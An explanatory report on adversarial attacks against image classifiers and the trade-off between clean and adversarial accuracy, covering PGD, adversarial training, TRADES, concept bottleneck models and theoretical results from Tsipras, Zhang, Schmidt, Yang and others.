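# Clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy in image classifiers: why they conflict, and whether structured concepts help

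## Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that reads a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the loss is low on a large set of labelled pictures. The loss is a score that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. A network trained this way can label new photographs very accurately and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them.

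In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the scale that the classifier GoogLeNet uses internally, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record and is invisible to a human. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures.

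Random noise of the same size does little harm, because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of every change so that the effects add up. They started with a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 the sum shifts by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss.

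### The attacker's limits and the two accuracies

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Any claim that a classifier resists attacks therefore depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted set as all valid images z whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

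Measuring the distance requires a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 to anything between 92 and 108, and can change every other value by up to the same amount at once. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values per picture, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. Croce and Hein's ℓ2 tests on the same pictures allow 0.5.

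Both norms are rough measures of whether two pictures look the same to a person. For example, a picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same but lies far outside either budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right set of perturbations depends on the application. They use norm limits because these are the standard benchmark.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because it tests the worst case. The results below are white-box unless otherwise stated.

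Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts against both, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A better attack may succeed on images where the tested one failed, so measured adversarial accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case figure.

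### One step of the attack

Most tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where x(t) is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. The computer first works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the same calculation as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. It then moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Finally, the projection moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one.

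Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, on the 0 to 255 scale. If a pixel value was originally 100, earlier steps have brought it to 107 and the gradient there is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget. Seven steps can move a value by 14, so one that starts at 92 can reach 106.

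PGD can fail even when a network is not robust. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. One published defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% adversarial accuracy against an improved PGD with this loss, but 0% when they changed the loss. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two PGD variants that adjust their step size automatically, one method that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses random search without gradients. It counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

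### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training procedure. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that aim with

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, S is the set of all perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss for a given picture and fixed weights. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this highest loss as small as possible on average. If the highest loss were close to zero, no attack within S could succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

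Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it by running PGD on each picture in a batch, then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training requires roughly eight times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues justified the procedure with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a weight update computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for such networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell consistently.

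Adversarial training fails when the attack used during training is too weak. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack with a large budget learned to handle that attack's narrow range of outputs but had no resistance to PGD. PGD looked much more dependable, reaching very similar loss values from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose reported adversarial accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's results show that it does not hold generally for other people's defences.

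Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training, but 87.3% with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found an exception when they trained on an equal mix of clean pictures and pictures altered by a one-step attack. Their clean error on handwritten digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarial training as one of the most effective defences and the loss of clean accuracy as an obstacle to its use. Papers use the term "adversarial training" both for training on a mix and for training on altered pictures alone, which matters when comparing their results.

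### Three kinds of concept structure

One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A birdwatcher relies on wing colour and beak shape, and changing each pixel value by 8/255 alters neither. Making a network base its decisions on such properties may therefore leave an attacker less to exploit. This report uses "regularised concept structure" to mean any constraint or training penalty on how a network represents concepts, such as requiring them to be named, separate, sparse or stable. These constraints and penalties fall into three families.

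The concept bottleneck model uses named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of human-specified concepts and then derive the answer from that list alone. In the notation of Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, the model is

f(x) = h(g(x))

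where g turns the picture into concept scores and h turns the scores into a class. For a set of 11,788 bird photographs known as CUB, g predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes and h picks one of 200 species.

In sequential training, g first learns to match the concept labels, and h then learns to predict the class from g's output. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. The joint model becomes an ordinary network when λ is near zero and approaches the sequential model when λ is very large. Koh and colleagues also tried independent training, in which h learns from the true concept labels. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because at test time h has to use predicted concepts that contain errors.

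The concept bottleneck can reduce clean accuracy. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 17.5% for the ordinary network, 19.9% for the joint model and 24.3% for the sequential one. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

Joint training recovers accuracy partly by loosening the constraint. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes single-concept models in which the jointly trained version made far fewer errors than a predictor given the concept's true value. This is possible only if the concept score also carries other information about the class. Rasheed and colleagues suspect that non-robust features can reach the final prediction in this way.

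The form h(g(x)) also gives no protection by itself. Rasheed and colleagues point out that an ordinary network has the same form, with unnamed features in place of the concepts. In both cases g is a neural network that takes pixels as input, and a white-box attacker can target it directly. If a bottleneck helps, it must be because concept training makes g more robust to attack.

A different approach leaves the features unnamed and adds a term to the training loss that grows when the directions that represent different features overlap, or when too many features are active on one picture. The aim is to keep a disturbance to one feature from affecting others, which can happen because networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions. This approach can be combined with the bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) uses labelled concepts together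 with others that the network learns without labels.

The remaining family of methods puts rules or a probability model on top of predicted attributes. One rule might be that a stop sign is red and octagonal. If an attack pushes the class output to "speed limit" while the attribute detectors still find a red octagon, the outputs contradict each other and the system can correct or reject the answer. The attacker then has to change several outputs consistently. How much harder that is depends on the detectors, which are also open to attack.

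### What a fair comparison has to show

The claim at issue is that such structure lets a classifier keep both accuracies high. To test this, a classifier with the structure should be compared with an ordinary adversarially trained network at the same budget, with the same data and model size. Suppose the ordinary network has 85% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy. A concept model with 86% and 52% is better. One with 90% and 40% has traded adversarial accuracy for clean accuracy, and an ordinary network trained with a smaller budget might do the same.

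Each condition covers something that can affect accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy declines as the training attack gets stronger, Croce and Hein attribute a gain in adversarial accuracy to additional training data, and Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks perform better under adversarial training. Concept labels complicate the condition on data because they provide information that an ordinary network doesn't receive. When Koh and colleagues trained a network without a bottleneck to predict the bird concepts as an additional task, its error fell from 17.5% to 16.2%. Any advantage of a concept model could therefore come entirely from its labels rather than its structure.

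An interpretable model can resist attack better than an ordinary network when neither has had adversarial training, even if it does worse when both have. On the bird photographs, Rasheed and colleagues found that without adversarial training, the sequential bottleneck beat the ordinary network by 10.7 percentage points under PGD with a budget of 0.005, about a sixth of 8/255. After both kinds of model were adversarially trained, the ordinary network led the bottleneck models by about nine points.

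## What proofs show about whether the two accuracies must conflict

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. One possible reason is that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy, in which case structured concepts could not help. Another is that such a classifier exists, but the training set is too small or the training method is unsuited to finding it. Researchers have proved versions of both explanations, mostly for simple artificial data. Each proof applies to photographs only if they have the property it relies on.

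### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known proof of a conflict. Their proof uses artificial data in which each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

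With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.2, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than two standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses this average therefore has 97.7% clean accuracy. The strong feature alone gives 95%, and the best combination of all the features gives about 99.2%.

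Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.4, twice η. Subtracting 0.4y from every weak feature moves the mean of their average from 0.2y to −0.2y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 2.3%. The best combination drops to about 10%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this sign keeps its 95% accuracy.

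The theorem covers every possible classifier on these data. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, adversarial accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

for any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

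The proof rests on one observation. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have under the opposite label. Consider an attacked example with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. The classifier cannot tell it from an unattacked example with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The answer "+1" is correct for the attacked example and incorrect for the unattacked one. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unattacked examples whose strong feature matches the label, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature does not. Then

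clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Since p is at least 0.5, each term in the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the corresponding term in the first, which gives the theorem. The argument does not depend on the training method or the number of training examples, so more data would not remove the conflict.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training raises adversarial accuracy but lowers clean accuracy in this setting. They considered a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Standard training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, so both accuracies equal p.

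The theorem assumes that the strong feature is imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy. The theorem also assumes that an attacker can make the weak features of one class exactly imitate those of the other, and nobody has shown that photographs of cats and dogs differ by a small fixed shift of this kind. The usual objection is that people label photographs accurately and do not notice changes of 8/255, so the features that survive an attack must be enough. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on such patterns and lose accuracy without them. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem. The proof shows only that some distributions have this conflict,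 which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the result.

### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the adversarial error, which is one minus adversarial accuracy, into two parts:

adversarial error = natural error + boundary error

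The natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier mislabels. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that a permitted change can move across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean and 47.0% adversarial accuracy, has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 40.3%.

This equation holds for any classifier and any data, but it does not imply a conflict, because training might reduce the boundary error without changing the natural error. To show that a conflict can occur, Zhang and colleagues use points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε, the attacker's budget, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer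 is wrong on half the points, and no attack can change its answer, so its natural and adversarial errors are both 50%.

The example works because the attacker can move a point to a place where the other label is true. For photographs, this would mean that changes of 8/255 could turn a picture of a cat into an actual picture of a dog. This is unrealistic for ordinary test pictures, and researchers choose perturbation limits small enough to avoid it.

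The practical product of the analysis is a training method called TRADES, which minimises

E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's output for picture x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second compares the output for that picture with the output for the worst picture within the budget, and makes no use of the correct label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. In the stripes example, a very small β leads to the classifier that follows the stripes and a very large one to the classifier with a constant answer.

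The second term of TRADES measures only whether the output changes, so a constant answer satisfies it perfectly, whereas adversarial accuracy also requires the label to be correct. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, points out that papers use "robustness" for different things and that some apparent contradictions between them come from this. Liu also derives a formula for classifiers with no bias towards any class. If A is clean accuracy and S is the share of predictions that a perturbation leaves unchanged, accuracy after the perturbation is A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S). When S is below one half, higher clean accuracy therefore means lower accuracy after the perturbation. This conflict has little relevance to worst-case attacks, because the second product counts wrong answers that the perturbation happens to correct, and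 an attacker would not perturb those images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

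As β increases, each additional point of adversarial accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased adversarial accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased adversarial accuracy by six points and reduced clean accuracy by about five. There was hardly any trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over the same range of β, clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.2%, and adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.1 rose from 91.1% to 95.7%.

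Such a curve describes one network, one training set and one method, so it is not a general law. With a larger network, TRADES at β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% adversarial accuracy, both higher than Mądry and colleagues' network achieved under a comparable attack. At β = 6, it reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% adversarial accuracy.

### When the training set is too small

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study how many examples are needed to find an accurate and robust classifier when one exists. Each example is a fixed vector θ of d numbers, multiplied by the label, plus random noise. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise is therefore much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

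One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new example the noise largely cancels out, while the small contributions of θ add up over all d coordinates.

Under attack, the noise no longer cancels. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, the attacker can shift the weighted sum by ε times the total size of the weights, and here most of that total is noise. To reduce this noise, the learner has to average many examples; about ε²√d are enough, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under attack. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

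The proof of this lower limit resembles that of Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. After seeing n examples, the learner has a best estimate of θ. If n is small, every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Given these n examples, the two classes now look the same, and any classifier is wrong half the time. Unlike in that theorem, more examples improve the estimate until its coordinates exceed ε and the attack stops working.

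Schmidt and colleagues also show that this theorem depends heavily on the type of noise. In their second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a given adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

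Colour photographs therefore lack the property that makes the second model easy. This does not prove that they behave like the first model, but experiments suggest a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could fit its training pictures even under attack, yet its adversarial accuracy on test pictures was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than adversarial accuracy did.

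The sample-size theorem explains why adversarial accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled pictures, which one would expect to help, or at least do no harm.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how it can do harm in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The true weights predict perfectly with or without perturbations, so in principle there is no conflict. But when there are fewer training examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the training data, and the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

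Suppose there are three features and the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third weight. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. The first is then off by 1 and the second is correct. Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) requires the first two weights to sum to 1, so the learner sets each to 0.5. Both are now off by 0.5, which is an improvement for the first weight but makes the second worse.

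With these true weights, the extra example raises clean error whenever the second feature's mean square in the data is more than three times the first's. If the mean square is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75. If both are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5.

In the general case, too, extra examples reduce the error in some directions and can increase it in others. Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the net effect. Clean error cannot rise if the features all vary equally and independently, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

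This result assumes that the perturbations never change the correct answer, which is roughly true for photographs at 8/255, and that the learner is a linear regression that chooses the smallest solution. Image classifiers are very different from linear regression, although they also have more weights than they need to fit their training sets, and their training also favours some solutions over others. The analysis is best read as showing that clean accuracy can fall without any conflict in the data.

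It predicts that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, which Raghunathan and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two findings may apply to different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a concurrent proof by Min and colleagues that, for small budgets, the loss first grows with the training set, then shrinks, and disappears with unlimited data. That proof also concerns a simplified model, so the disagreement remains open for real networks.

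The analysis also suggests a remedy, robust self-training, which other researchers had already proposed. A network with standard training first labels many unlabelled pictures. A second network then trains adversarially on these and the original pictures, which keeps its predictions close to those of the first. For the linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never has higher clean error than standard training, and that its adversarial error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10 the method recovered part of the lost clean accuracy.

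### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the two accuracies do not inherently conflict on common image datasets. They measured how close pictures from different classes are to each other. If the smallest distance is more than twice the budget, no attacker can move two such pictures to the same point, so the situation in the stripes example cannot arise. The distances below are ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

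| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few training pictures in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were either duplicates with different labels or extremely noisy. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while an attack may change each value by at most 8 steps.

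From separation they derive a classifier with perfect accuracy on both counts. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. For an unaltered picture the distance is 0 for the correct class and at least 2r for every other. A change of size r can raise the first to r at most, and lower the others to r at least, so the correct class still comes out nearest. (At exactly r there can be a tie, which any smaller budget avoids.)

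The proof is correct, but it applies to every picture that could ever occur in each class, while the measurements cover only the pictures in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that we should therefore expect both accuracies to be high.

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data are a counterexample to this inference. With the numbers used earlier, where the budget is 0.4, a sample of 50,000 examples from their distribution would easily pass the separation test, although the theorem rules out a classifier that does well on both measures. Two examples from different classes are within 0.8 of each other only if none of their 100 weak features differs by more than 0.8, and the probability of this is about 1 in 10^38 for any given pair. Yang and colleagues object that the theorem's distribution is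 not separated. This is true of the full distribution, but no realistic sample would reveal it. The measurements do rule out the explanation that the attacker's budget is large enough to turn test pictures into known pictures of another class. The performance of human vision is probably better evidence on whether photographs as a whole allow both accuracies to be high.

### Why existence is not enough

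Even if the classes are separated, the classifier in the proof cannot be used in practice, because it needs to know every possible member of each class. With a finite training set, the obvious substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training picture. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculated how many pictures would guarantee that this works. If a robust classifier exists for an ℓ∞ budget of δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training pictures are enough for 99% average adversarial accuracy at half that budget, where d is the number of values in each picture and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If δ is half the smallest distance measured within the CIFAR-10 training set, the formula gives 37 × 10^3072 pictures. Better methods could need far fewer, but separation alone does not guarantee that they will.

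Prach and Lampert also proved that for some data no method can do much better. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of problems where each problem has a classifier with 100% adversarial accuracy, and a simple learner always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet every learner's adversarial accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

For n = 50,000, each example has 23 features. The first 22 are random signs, +1 or −1, and a random lookup table assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. Its sign gives perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set the feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the lookup table, and 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of its entries. Because the table is random, the learner can only guess the rest.

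Photographs are surely not as hard to learn as a random table, since similar pictures tend to have the same label. But the contrast between a small signal that is easy to learn and a large one that is hard to learn may carry over to them. Prach and Lampert report that CIFAR-10 contains directions with very little variation that still allow accurate classification when there is no attacker.

The amount of separation also affects how many training examples are needed. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), if a linear boundary separates the classes by exactly the margin needed for robustness, the number of examples required can grow in proportion to the dimension. With some extra margin, that number no longer depends on the dimension. This is encouraging for CIFAR-10, where the measured distances are more than three times the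 minimum, but the result assumes a linear boundary, and no linear classifier works well on CIFAR-10 images.

Network size may be an obstacle too. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, need a size exponential in the input dimension to get adversarial error on new data below a certain constant, even for some well-separated classes with a linear boundary. A far smaller network can fit the training examples robustly. Like the lookup table, this is a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs.

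Yang and colleagues' experiments fit the view that the difficulty lies in extending robustness to new pictures. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of unaltered training pictures and about 93% of attacked ones, but on test pictures the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. It therefore came close to the classifier that the separation argument says is possible, but only on the pictures it had seen. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped in some cases. With TRADES at β = 6, it raised adversarial accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% and lowered adversarial accuracy by less than half a point. The network with standard training had 93.8% clean accuracy, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

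### Results from 2026

Recent theory has not settled whether the two accuracies must conflict, partly because the theorems start from different assumptions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. Its data come from normal distributions, which always overlap. Except in a special case, adversarial training lowers these models' clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

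Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for two-class problems. They compare, among all possible classifiers, the one with the highest clean accuracy to the one with the lowest adversarial error. For a budget ε, the distance between the two decision boundaries within any bounded region is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The two classifiers converge as the budget shrinks to zero. This is compatible with a fixed loss of accuracy at a fixed budget, since that loss may shrink with the budget.

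Morris and colleagues contrast their work with earlier results about overly simple classifiers, and wrongly count Tsipras and colleagues' theorem among these. The theorem covers every classifier, so it still holds when more flexible ones are allowed. The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Morris and colleagues assume that examples can occur everywhere in the region, with a probability that varies continuously, and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature does not satisfy these assumptions because it takes only two values. Photographs would not satisfy them either if, as Yang and colleagues suppose, their classes have empty space between them.

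The guarantees are also hard to apply to real images. In the smooth case, the limit on the distance between the two boundaries is proportional to d × ε, which is about 95 for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining constant is below about 0.01, the theorem doesn't restrict where the two boundaries lie. For finite training sets, the guarantee from Morris and colleagues requires at least ε^(−1.5d) examples, a number with almost 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

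## Training experiments on why clean accuracy falls

The proofs leave several causes possible. Adversarial training may make a network ignore patterns that are useful on ordinary pictures. The network may be too small for the harder task, or training may push the decision boundary further from some pictures than the budget requires. To find out which of these happens on real photographs, researchers change one part of training, such as the pictures, the network's size or the perturbations, and measure how both accuracies change.

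### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave non-robust features an exact definition. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

and it is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

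E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, because an attacker can make its average negative. By this definition, the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data are non-robust. The strong feature is robustly useful, because an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can only reduce its average from 0.9 to 0.5.

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to sort them. They first adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training picture x, they recorded g(x), the values in the network's last hidden layer. They then took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until its values in that layer were close to g(x). They gave the adjusted picture the label of x. The features that the robust network responds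 to in this picture therefore fit the label, while the other features come from the random starting picture and have no systematic connection with the label.

The result was a "robust" dataset, on which a new network received standard training. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way, but took g from a network with standard training. All tests used the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

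| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset was trained without attacks, yet it resisted some, so vulnerability depends on the training pictures as well as the training method. The experiment is much less informative about clean accuracy. Training on the robust dataset lowered it by about ten points, but training on the control dataset lowered it by nearly eight, so most of the loss probably comes from the way the pictures were made. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, clean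 accuracy was higher with the robust dataset (84.5%) than with the control (81.5%).

They also found less robustness in their replication. Against an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, the network trained on the robust dataset had 2.0% adversarial accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had interpreted a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, which a network learns again under standard training.

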